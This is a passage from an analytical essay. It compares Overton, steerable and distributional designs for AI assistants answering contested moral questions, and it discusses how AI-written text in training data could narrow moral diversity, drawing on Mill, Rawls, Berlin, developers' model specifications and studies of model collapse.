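The experiment needs answers in all three designs, ideally from one model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that can produce them. Six small models, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, each comment on a question. For an Overton answer, a larger model summarises all the comments. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits a requested attribute and answers from it. For a distributional answer, it calculates its answer probabilities after reading each comment and averages them using population weights. The system improved on ordinary models in all three modes, but it isn't ideal here because its small models represent American political media rather than moral outlooks, and its distributional target for ambiguous moral dilemmas was assumed to be a 50–50 split rather than measured.

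Simple prompting may work as well. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark that tests all three designs on health questions, found that prompting gave better results than Modular Pluralism. Developers can also train a model for one design, as Fu and colleagues did for Overton answers. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) got its best steerable results from reinforcement learning and left the other two designs to future work. But if each design used a differently trained model, nobody could tell whether a difference in the results came from the design or the training. Prompting one model for every text, and using ordinary software to select the views each text covers, would make the comparison cleaner.

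The training could follow Kovač and colleagues, who trained the first model in each chain on 8,000 human texts and each later model on 4,000 texts from the growing pool. They started each model from a fresh base model and repeated each chain five times. An experiment could run such chains for the single-answer, Overton, steerable and distributional assistants, plus one chain with only human text. Each assistant should contribute the same number of words rather than the same number of answers, because Overton answers are longer. Testing the Overton design with both equal and proportional space, and the steerable design with and without a default, would show which of the assumptions above matter.

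Liu and Han's experiment suggests how to separate real effects from chance. They used the same prompts and random seeds in every version, then repeated versions with different seeds to measure how much the results varied when only the seed changed. When one model wrote half the shared pool, the distance from the equal-share version was 5.0 and 6.9 times the distance between two equal-share runs.

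Detecting a change in how often a rare view appears requires a large sample. Kovač and colleagues measured each generation on 250 texts, which would contain about five defences of D if its true share were 2%. Researchers would need about 11,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true share of 2% from one of 1.5%.

Software would have to classify that many answers, and its mistakes could easily be larger than the effect. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. On average, 77% of the stances it assigned were right, and it found 88% of the documents that took one. If a classifier found 88% of the texts for D but wrongly assigned 1% of all other texts to D, it would measure a true share of 2% as 2.7%. Researchers could correct for this with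 a hand-checked sample, as in the estimates of AI text on the web. They should also avoid that paper's overall score, which is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum, because it ignores neutral text. The score is the same for 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents as for 6 supporting, 4 opposing and 90 neutral ones, so it would miss the main change that Overton answers are likely to cause.

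The final models should answer each moral question freely, make a forced choice between views, and defend a particular view on request. If the model trained on Overton answers mentioned C more often but didn't choose it more often, mentions would have little effect as endorsements, and e would be close to 0. The defences would show whether the model could still give several good reasons for D.

A second stage would have to include people, whose reactions Kovač and colleagues acknowledge leaving out. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside AI companies could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers. The extension could randomly assign each participant to one design for several months. Participants would write about the same moral questions before and after this period, without AI help. For each design, researchers could then estimate b by dividing the change in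 the participants' mix of views by the gap between the mix in their first texts and the mix they had read.

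## Which kinds of moral diversity are worth keeping

An experiment could show whether an assistant makes D rarer in later models, but not whether that would be a loss. The three designs differ on what is worth keeping. Overton pluralism is meant to preserve the range of defensible views, including those that few people hold. Steerable pluralism is meant to preserve individual choice, so the overall mix of views matters less than whether each user can get the perspective they want. Distributional pluralism is meant to reflect what people think, including opinions the developer considers mistaken.

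Philosophers have given other reasons to value moral disagreement, mostly with governments and societies in mind. Their best-known arguments don't correspond exactly to the three pluralist designs, and none of them supports keeping views in their current proportions.

### Mill on error and sincere advocates

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), starts from the fact that people make mistakes. We feel sure of opinions that everyone around us shares, but we live among those people by chance. The same influences that make someone an Anglican in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Beijing. Every age has also held opinions that later ages found absurd. People can correct their errors through experience and discussion, but only if someone is free to point the errors out.

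One objection is that we still have to act on our best judgment, and developers have to train their models on something. Mill agrees, but he distinguishes presuming an opinion true because it has survived every challenge from assuming it true in order to prevent challenges. By that standard, an assistant could condemn slavery without hedging while its developer kept the old arguments for slavery in the training text.

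Mill was arguing against coercion, and an assistant that never mentions D doesn't stop anyone from defending it. But he also thought arguments have no effect until people encounter them, and he feared the quiet suppression of half the truth more than open conflict. An assistant that omits an argument from millions of answers could keep people from encountering it, even if no one bans it.

Our fallibility is a reason to keep every view findable, but a few good defences of each in an archive might be enough for that. Mill's other arguments require more. He thought opposing opinions usually each contain part of the truth. In his example, eighteenth-century admirers of civilisation were nearer the truth overall than their critic Rousseau, but Rousseau saw things they missed, such as the value of a simple life. Similarly, D could be wrong as a whole and still include a good point about wool production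 that nobody else makes. This is a reason to preserve arguments even when their conclusions are mistaken.

Mill argued that even true beliefs need opponents, because people who never hear a belief challenged forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. He thought people should hear the other side's arguments in their most persuasive form from "persons who actually believe them", not just from their own teachers.

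This counts against relying on Overton answers, which resemble a teacher's summary. In the earlier example, these answers made mentions of D more common but defences of it rarer. Mill did praise people who state their opponents' views honestly and leave out nothing that supports those views. He would presumably have welcomed a good summary, but not as a replacement for the advocates.

A steered defence of D meets part of Mill's requirement, because the model can make the case persuasively, but the text may not express anyone's belief. Mill accepted a devil's advocate as a fallback where no real opponents exist, and real vegans do exist. He also thought that a clash of opinions mainly benefits calm bystanders, because partisans tend to dig in. A steerable assistant defends D to people who ask it to, many of whom already agree with D, so bystanders would have to come across the defence somewhere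 else.

Mill also gives a reason to depart from proportional shares. On major practical questions, such as property versus equality, he thought the minority side deserved more encouragement because it represents neglected interests. A distributional assistant would present that side only in proportion to its current support. But Mill didn't say how much extra attention it should get, and he wasn't talking about every fringe opinion.

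### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

John Rawls (1997) argues in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that lasting moral disagreement is the normal result of free institutions. Its causes include what Rawls (2005) calls the burdens of judgment in *Political Liberalism*. Sensible people can reach different conclusions when they have to weigh different kinds of evidence and different values against one another.

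Sorensen and colleagues allow an answer to count as reasonable if significant swaths of the population agree with it. Rawls instead describes reasonable citizens as offering one another fair terms of cooperation, which they believe others could accept as free and equal people rather than because someone dominates or manipulates them.

Rawls applies this test to the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted settlers in each western territory to decide for themselves whether to allow slavery. Rawls considers Lincoln's position reasonable and Douglas's unreasonable, because slavery denies people equal basic liberties. Douglas had plenty of support and kept his Senate seat, but under this test popular support does not affect whether a position is reasonable.

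A developer who used Rawls's test to set an Overton window could therefore include a view with 2% support and exclude one with 60%. The test wouldn't narrow the meat debate much, since supporters of all four views can treat one another as equal citizens. It also doesn't settle what people owe to animals.

Rawls would probably object to using his test this way. He meant public reason for judges, officials and candidates dealing with fundamental political questions, and explicitly excluded the media and the wider culture, which is where a chat about meat belongs. Even in politics, he wanted debate to stay open to new conceptions of justice so that groups formed by social change could make their claims heard, and a permanent list of reasonable views would prevent that.

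Rawls's argument gives us reason to be suspicious if disagreement disappears, though no reason to keep people disagreeing. If nearly all new moral text came to support A, we should check whether people had been persuaded or whether models had stopped producing anything else.

### Berlin on values that conflict

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin argues that some moral conflicts would remain even if everyone were wise and well informed. Liberty, equality and justice are real values, but more of one can mean less of another, and no common scale measures them. He rejects the idea that a slide rule could in principle settle moral choices. Post-training comes uncomfortably close to that idea when a reward model gives every reply a single score.

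Berlin's argument is about the values behind people's verdicts. Suppose two corpora both contain the four views on meat in the original shares. People in the first appeal to suffering, tradition, religious duty, farmers' livelihoods and personal freedom, while every text in the second is about suffering. The argument gives us reason to prefer the first corpus, even though both have the same effective number of views. It also implies that the narrow range of values that Russo and colleagues found in models' advice is a problem separate from the mismatch in verdicts.

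Berlin was a pluralist who wanted absolute limits on how people may treat one another. He gave torture and declaring someone guilty without trial as examples of crossing them. A model could therefore represent many values and still give some firm verdicts.

People have not always prized diversity. *The One and the Many*, a First Things review of Berlin's essays, notes that he dated a true appreciation of it to the middle of the eighteenth century. Many moral traditions teach that there is one right way to live, so a developer who treats diversity as good in itself disagrees with some of the views in the corpus. Berlin accepted that later generations might not share his pluralism, but he didn't think a principle had to last forever to be worth defending.

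### When agreement is progress

Mill thought that human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that nobody disputes any more. He regretted that a truth becomes less vivid when nobody opposes it, and wanted teachers to find a substitute for opponents, such as Socratic questioning. But he didn't think this loss outweighed the benefit of agreement.

More diversity isn't always better. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a community's diversity as roughly the average rarity of its members. The effective number of views is an average of this kind. If a view's rarity is 1 divided by its share, A has a rarity of about 1.7 and D has a rarity of 50, and the effective number is the geometric mean of rarity across all texts. Suppose 2% of texts came to praise cruelty to farm animals for its own sake, and the other views shrank in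 proportion. The effective number would rise from 2.58 to 2.79, but the corpus would not be better.

Rios-Sialer accepts that diversity means something only relative to a context, and asks the people affected to specify which differences matter. The paper also gives reasons to value what is rare. Unusual cases can reveal patterns that typical ones hide, and some have very large effects, though the examples of these include security flaws and driverless cars, which are weak evidence about moral opinions. The paper also argues that rare outputs may preserve traces of people neglected in the historical record. This reason applies much better to morality, because a minority's moral views often describe harms that the majority never experiences.

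Keeping a view in circulation also has drawbacks, and they affect some people more than others. If assistants kept presenting racial equality as an open question, the people whose equality was being questioned would suffer most. Some views should lose supporters, and a design that preserves those views does harm.

However, moral progress doesn't have to end in agreement. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines it as doing better by a given moral objective with the same resources, without assuming that everyone converges on one correct morality. For example, supporters of B could get much better at protecting farm animals while supporters of C still thought farming was wrong.

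Agreement isn't proof of progress either, so it matters how people reached it. Probably the best argument for distributional pluralism is that people should change their minds for their own reasons, not because a company's product repeated one answer. Under the assumptions used earlier, an assistant that tracks current opinion doesn't itself shift that opinion. But current opinion may already be the result of propaganda or exclusion, and the assistant would reproduce their effects too.

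### Abolition and the divine right of kings

Suppose AI assistants had existed in the United States in 1830, when few white Americans wanted to abolish slavery immediately. Suppose 2% of free people (an invented figure) and every enslaved person wanted immediate abolition. The census that year counted about 2 million enslaved people in a population of 12.9 million, so about 17% of the whole population would have supported it, but a pollster would have asked only free people and found 2% support.

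In 1830, a distributional assistant would have defended the immediate abolition of slavery in 2 or 17 of every 100 answers, depending on whose opinions the developer counted. An Overton assistant with a 5% cut-off would have omitted abolition at 2% and included it at 17%. The choice of whom to count would have mattered more than the choice between these designs. Rawls's test would have admitted abolition whatever its support, but someone living in 1830 would have had to judge whether it passed. Mill warned that people make their worst mistakes when they suppress an opinion because they consider it immoral.

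A steerable assistant would have written pamphlets for the abolitionists, which would have helped a small movement with a lot to publish. It would also have written pamphlets for slaveholders, who could afford to print more, and most enslaved people could not have used it at all.

The divine right of kings rightly declined. This doctrine held that monarchs receive their authority from God and their subjects may not resist them. It was influential in seventeenth-century Europe, and Rawls lists it among the doctrines that cannot support a constitutional democracy. A distributional assistant with up-to-date figures would have given it less weight as people abandoned it. A steerable assistant could still write a royalist sermon for a history student. An Overton assistant might have presented it as a serious option for too long, especially if its own answers had kept the doctrine above the cut-off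 for inclusion. A single-answer assistant built when the doctrine was most popular would have taught it to nearly everyone.

The effective number of views, like any measure based only on current shares, cannot distinguish a growing view with 2% support from a declining one with the same support. People can still judge the arguments for each view if those arguments remain available. A developer can keep old texts that defend each view without having a model write new arguments for both.

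### Fixing present values

The formal lock-in model described earlier concerns confidence in a false estimate. A further, moral worry is that AI could preserve the values of the time when it was built. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they will come to care about. An AI system built in 2026 might neglect digital sentience, the possibility that software could have experiences that matter morally. If people recognised its importance by 2050, the system might be too entrenched to change. Berlin made the related point that an inflexible standard sooner or later meets some human development it doesn't fit, and its defenders then try to force society to fit the standard.

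The 2050 scenario assumes that AI systems dominate government decisions, which goes well beyond repeated training. As long as people keep writing and developers keep using what they write, new values can enter the corpus. Training is more likely to do harm by delaying those values, as an Overton cut-off or an old survey does.

It is also desirable to keep some moral answers fixed. Few people would want a model's opposition to torture to depend on the latest poll. But every generation has been confident that certain moral questions were settled, and has been wrong about some of them. One way to reduce this risk is to be firm about how a model behaves while allowing a wider range of moral views in the text it learns from. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) supports using more varied text, arguing that models that never learn the darker side of human behaviour will be brittle, like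 an immune system raised in sterile isolation. The analogy doesn't test that claim, and a model could learn about cruelty from histories without reading much praise of it.

### Many answers within one set of categories

An assistant can offer several answers and still describe the problem the same way in all of them. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this ontological flattening. It happens when a system turns a contested idea into a fixed category or score, hides the disagreement about it, and gives the people affected no real way to challenge the category. Listing many answers, steering between perspectives and matching a population's distribution of views can all leave the categories unchanged.

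One of Mushkani's cases is a project to make AI-generated pictures of public spaces more inclusive. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The dataset contained 37,710 pairwise comparisons of images, and majority voting turned judgments on several criteria into a single preference for each pair. People preferred the trained model's pictures more often than the original model's, but they often judged a pair neutral. A neutral judgment might mean that two goals conflicted or that the pictures didn't show enough to decide, and forcing a preference erases that difference.

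The meat example has a similar problem. All four views are about when eating meat is permissible, but 54% of the American adults in Pew's survey said it was not a moral issue. If a developer discarded those replies as non-answers, the share who said "wrong" would rise from 4% to 9%. A distributional assistant could match the new figures perfectly and still misrepresent the public. An Overton assistant could list all four views without mentioning that most respondents did not consider eating meat a moral issue.

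Adding "not a moral issue" as a fifth view would fix that mistake but could leave deeper assumptions in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin* gives the idea that humans are wholly different from animals as an example of a basic concept that has not lasted. If every text in a corpus reflected that assumption, all four views could keep their shares while a question people used to argue about disappeared.

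Mushkani accepts simplification if the system has a limited scope, its designers explain their choices and record known dissent, and the people affected can have the categories revised. Mushkani proposes giving those people authority over the categories as well as the answers. For questions about meat, this group might include farmers, slaughterhouse workers, vegans and religious communities. Animals can't take part, so somebody would have to speak for them, and who should do so is part of the dispute.

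Mushkani would let a developer exclude views that deny other people equal standing, but the developer should publicly identify the excluded claim, give the reason, record who decided, and allow appeals. The evidence for all this is still thin, consisting of 11 expert interviews and three cases about streets and public spaces. Nobody has yet shown that the proposed procedures improve outcomes.

### Which measure each argument favours

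These arguments call for different measurements of the same corpus:

| Reason for keeping diversity | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Any view might be right (Mill) | How many views have at least one full defence |
| Mistaken views contain partial truths (Mill) | The effective number of distinct reasons, including reasons for unpopular views |
| Beliefs need real opponents (Mill) | How many people argue for each view in their own writing |
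| Free people reasonably disagree (Rawls) | Coverage of views compatible with equal citizenship, whatever their support |
| Values conflict and have no common scale (Berlin) | The effective number of values that people appeal to |
| People should change their minds for their own reasons | Distance from the current mix in human text |
| Categories should stay open to challenge (Mushkani) | The share of human texts that fit none of the listed views |

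A corpus can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a developer who reports only the effective number of views has made a moral choice about which losses matter.

Some of these goals are much easier to meet than others. Keeping at least one full defence of every known view mostly requires a good archive of human writing. Developers can also generate text that covers more reasons and values, provided the model hasn't lost them. They can't generate sincere human opponents, so meeting Mill's demand for people who believe what they argue depends on those people continuing to write and developers continuing to collect their work.

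## What deployed assistants do, and what can be combined

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their assistants to behave. Neither company organises its rules around the three designs, but on contested moral questions the rules mostly amount to an Overton answer by default and a steered answer on request.

### The developers' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directed the model to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, explain how much support each had, and give each attention in proportion to that support. If a user asked for the case for one side, the model was supposed to argue it well. A few moral questions were exempt from the neutral default. For example, if asked whether slavery is ever acceptable, the model was supposed to answer that it is wrong.

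In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 rules on disputed questions are therefore probably still a fair guide, though their wording may have changed.

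Two additions matter for moral questions. One covers using earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what a person wants, and the other covers users who might change their minds on reflection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to point out overlooked consequences and help people think, but not to treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. For example, an assistant could tell a meat-eater who is upset by factory farming about arguments for C, the view that eating meat is wrong, but it shouldn't push the person towards C because it expects them to end up there.

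OpenAI says it leaves so much to users because it values their autonomy and intellectual freedom. In March 2026, it wrote that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good argument for steerability, but OpenAI still influences the default, which most users may never change.

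Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has similar rules. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political subjects. Claude should also be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms its supporters would recognise. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies to disagreements about values or unclear evidence. Claude should state well-established facts plainly.

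| Rule | Company | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| Describe significant views, with attention in proportion to support | OpenAI (2025) | Overton, proportional space |
| Give balanced information and don't volunteer opinions | Anthropic | Overton |
| Make the case for a side when asked | Both | Steerable |
| Use memories and context to infer what the user wants | OpenAI (2026) | Steerable, but the user may not have chosen a perspective |
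| Condemn slavery without presenting another side | OpenAI (2025) | None, because the question counts as having a correct answer |
| Decline to share an opinion | Anthropic | None |

None of these rules is distributional. An assistant that told 8% of users that eating meat is wrong and 60% that it is permissible would break both companies' default rules.

### What models leave out in practice

Requiring a model to describe the significant views doesn't guarantee that it will. On OvertonBench, the models' answers represented only about four in ten views. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, September 2026) shows more precisely what answers can omit. The researchers asked 29 models how to deal with climate change and recorded which solutions they mentioned.

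The researchers tested eight open model families, each in three versions: a text predictor, a post-trained model of similar size, and a larger post-trained model. They also tested ClimateGPT, which specialises in climate questions, and four fast, low-cost models from leading developers, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano. They wrote 64 versions of the question and sampled each 50 times per model, for 92,800 answers. Another model extracted the key terms, which the researchers sorted into 48 topics using software and manual checks. The sorting was 89% accurate on a test set.

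Post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often, and social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less often. For the larger models, it multiplied the odds of mentioning renewable energy by about 44.7. The paper describes this as 44.7 times more likely, which overstates the change because odds are not probabilities. If a text predictor mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 44.7 would raise that to about 92%, which is less than five times as often.

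The four low-cost models from leading developers mostly followed the same pattern, mentioning many topics either nearly always or never, but they brought up nuclear energy and carbon pricing more than the older models did. When asked to brainstorm before answering, they mentioned renewables less automatically, but they still almost never mentioned alternative economic systems, and they mentioned clean transport less often. ClimateGPT's answers stayed closest to those of the text predictors. Peter and colleagues conclude that pluralism requires specialised models, but one such model is weak evidence for that conclusion.

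They found similar narrowing when they asked about poverty and homelessness. Post-training increased mentions of universal basic income and worker retraining, and reduced mentions of reforms to pensions and landlords' practices.

The study is limited in an important way as a test of the Overton default, because a typical prompt asked for the best concrete solution in one sentence. The model had to choose, and "concrete" may have favoured technology over social change. The results don't show that the same models would omit these topics from a long, balanced answer. But people do ask assistants for the best solution or the best argument, and they can't tell from a single reply what is missing across all of them. If thousands of people asked for the best argument against eating meat and nearly all of them got the one about animal suffering, the other arguments for C would become rarer in the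 corpus, even if every model followed its developer's rules.

### Modular Pluralism

Missing views can be recovered from other models. *Modular Pluralism*, the 2024 system described earlier, has a main model draw on comments from small "community" models, in a different way for each mode. Developers don't need to retrain the main model or see its internals, although the distributional mode does need its output probabilities.

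The researchers tested the Overton mode on situations for which an earlier project had listed relevant values. With ChatGPT as the main model, the answers covered 29.0% of the listed values, compared with 19.3% for the best alternative. This is a 50% relative improvement, but the answers still missed about seven in ten values. Human judges also compared the system with ChatGPT prompted to reflect diverse views. They found the system's answer more pluralistic 63% of the time and the prompted answer more pluralistic 17% of the time. Prompting tended to produce a rigid "on one hand, on the other" formula, which would be bad to repeat throughout training data.

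The gains in the other modes were smaller. To test steering, the researchers gave the model a demographic attribute and checked whether its most likely survey answer matched the group's most common one. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4%. This test considers only each group's most common answer, so it can't detect whether the model ignores disagreement within the group. In the distributional mode, the system's distance from the target on moral dilemmas was on average 16.1% smaller than the strongest alternative's. Ordinary post-trained models did well on clear dilemmas and badly on ambiguous ones, text predictors did the reverse, and the system fell between them.

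Later work has outperformed it in some cases, as the *VITAL* and *Demographic Pluralism* results described earlier show. The modular approach still has an advantage for rare views. If the main model has lost the arguments for D, the view that all commercial use of animals is wrong, prompting can't recover them, but a developer could train a small model on writing by D's supporters and add it to the pool.

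### Working through one combination

The companies' rules suggest a combined design in which the assistant presents several views by default and argues from a particular perspective when a user asks for it. Developers would use sampling only to simulate populations, for example to test a survey.

The earlier publication example can illustrate the effect on a corpus. With an Overton default, 64% of the published answers were summaries and 36% were steered arguments, many requested by campaigners. Suppose these answers make up a quarter of the moral corpus, all documents are equally long, and every summary mentions all four views.

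| View | Share in human text | Documents that argue for it | Documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: permissible | 60% | 47.7% | 63.8% |
| B: permissible if treated well | 30% | 24.3% | 40.4% |
| C: wrong | 8% | 9.1% | 25.2% |
| D: all commercial use wrong | 2% | 2.8% | 18.9% |

With summaries alone, documents arguing for D would fall to 1.5%. Steered answers more than make up for that loss because D's supporters ask for and publish many of them. A moderate view like B gets no such help. Combining summaries with steered answers keeps rare views visible and well defended, but it also gives campaigners more influence.

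Simulated survey answers would add short verdicts to future training data, in the same proportions as in whichever population the developer chose. They would do little harm in a private file, but if someone published a thousand of them without saying that a model wrote them, a later model could learn from them as if a thousand people had given them.

The parts can also interfere with each other. Memory can turn the default answer into a steered one, since an assistant that remembers a user's vegan recipes may start to favour C when it is supposed to be balanced. The developer could prevent this by letting memories affect the examples and level of detail but not the space each view receives. The developer would also have to keep the default's cut-off separate from the list of perspectives the assistant refuses to adopt. If D fell below the cut-off and the assistant also refused to argue for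 it, the combination would lose its main advantage over a plain Overton assistant.

Simulation conflicts with the other two parts because, as the Spectrum Tuning experiments suggested, a model that reproduces a population's answers well may be a worse assistant. Developers might therefore need two models. Some users will also reject the summary and ask what the assistant itself thinks. They haven't named a perspective for it to adopt, and a randomly drawn opinion would be a strange reply to a sincere question. Anthropic's rule lets Claude decline to answer, which at least avoids adding another verdict to future training data.

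### Filters, labels and reserved human text

Developers can also act on text after an assistant has written it, most obviously by removing AI text before training. Suppose AI text makes up 25% of the moral corpus, and a detector catches 75% of it while wrongly flagging 5% of human text. For every 100 texts, deleting the flagged ones would leave 6.25 by AI and 71.25 by people, so the AI share would fall to about 8%.

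However, the detector's mistakes could introduce a new bias. The main detector in the study of the web wrongly flagged pages that combined English with another language far more often than English-only pages. If all the human writing in favour of D were on such pages and everything else were in English only, filtering with that detector would cut D's share of human text from 2% to 1.5%. The single-answer assistant caused an equally large loss in the earlier comparison.

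Labels attached at the time of writing would avoid these mistakes, but few people disclose that they used AI. A developer can build in a watermark, a pattern in word choice that software can detect, though paraphrasing weakens it. With labelled text, a developer could also keep the steered defences of D and give them less weight, whereas a perfect filter would remove them along with all other AI-written text.

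A more useful label would include the instruction. For each answer, developers could record the question, the perspective requested and, for a simulated answer, the population. In the combined example, the documents without instructions would then argue for D 1.6% of the time instead of 2.8%, so campaigners' requests would have less effect on the model's unprompted answers. This is easy with chat logs and synthetic data, but it mostly fails on the web, where users usually post answers without the instruction.

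A developer can mix reserved human text into training to pull the model back towards human views, as explained earlier, or keep it out of training and use it to measure change. Measuring change takes far less text. A random sample of 10,000 human texts would estimate D's 2% share to within about 0.3 percentage points. The developer would need to regularly add new texts that it could confirm were written by people, or the sample would only show what people used to think.

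These measures have limits even in simpler settings. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) review earlier research and note that filtering, adding fresh data and diversifying the training data usually slowed the decline of models trained on AI text without stopping it. They add that reliably separating human from AI text is often impractical.

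### Several models instead of one

Hodel and West tested whether a group of different models declines more slowly than a single one. They started with copies of a small language model and divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training on its part, each model read passages of 128 tokens and wrote the next 128. The researchers pooled and shuffled the models' output, divided it equally again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They did this with two model families, OPT and GPT-2, and measured how well the models predicted original Wikipedia text.

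A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data. It remained the best choice for up to three rounds with OPT and up to two with GPT-2. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best in both families. The group of 16 started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved over time. With a larger version of OPT, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Replacing 10% of the AI text with original text in every round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

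Hodel and West explain this by asking whether new text is better than what a model already knows:

gap = distance(training text, original text) − distance(model, original text)

Training on the text improves the model when the gap is clearly negative and makes it worse when the gap is clearly positive. A model can learn little from its own output because that output resembles the model, mistakes included. Another model may have kept something that this one lost. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers introduced it to account for their results and haven't tested it independently.

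In the main experiment, using more models left less data for each, and training less on poor text can itself be an advantage. Follow-up tests suggested that this couldn't fully explain the result. When the researchers combined different model families instead of dividing the data, the single model's early advantage could disappear. The main experiment also generated text by searching for highly probable sequences, which gave much more repetitive results than ordinary sampling in Taori and Hashimoto's work, so a single deployed model might decline more slowly. A group of models could also predict Wikipedia well without preserving moral views, since all of them could favour A.

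The number of models matters less than how they differ and how much each one writes. Hodel and West measure model diversity with the same formula used for the effective number of views. If one of four models wrote 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the effective number of models would be about 2.6. Even 2.6 would be accurate only if the models were completely different from one another, but Peter and colleagues found the same topics fading across eight model families, and Liu and Han's eight models drifted in a shared direction.

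In the loop equation, only the average mix of the assistants' answers matters, so four assistants that all answer A have the same effect as one. If one of the four switched to B, then at a synthetic share of 25%, B's share of the corpus would rise from 22.5% to 28.8%, but D's would stay at 1.5%. Adding assistants protects D only if at least one of them answers D.

### How much the choice of design would still matter

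Filtering brings the designs closer together because it lowers the synthetic share of the corpus, and the corpus's distance from human text is proportional to that share. With the imperfect filter above, and with its errors spread evenly across the views, the distance would fall from 10 percentage points to 3.2 for the single-answer assistant, from 8 to 2.6 for the steerable assistant, and from 7.2 to 2.3 for the Overton assistant that gives each view equal space. It would stay at zero for the distributional assistant.

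Filtering AI text out of training data doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read it. In the earlier calculation where human writing moved towards the mixed corpus, the single-answer assistant raised support for A from 60% to 80% of human text in about 27 rounds. A perfect filter wouldn't change that result, because people would still read the unfiltered web. The next model would train only on human writing, but 80% of that writing would support A. Recording instructions has the same weakness if readers never see them.

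Using several assistants can change both what people read and what models learn if the assistants give different answers. Hodel and West recommend that companies measure how much the models they run disagree with other models in use. For moral questions, such a test would need to compare reasons as well as verdicts. It would also need to include requests for a single best argument, because a default of balanced answers does little to prevent similar answers to those requests.
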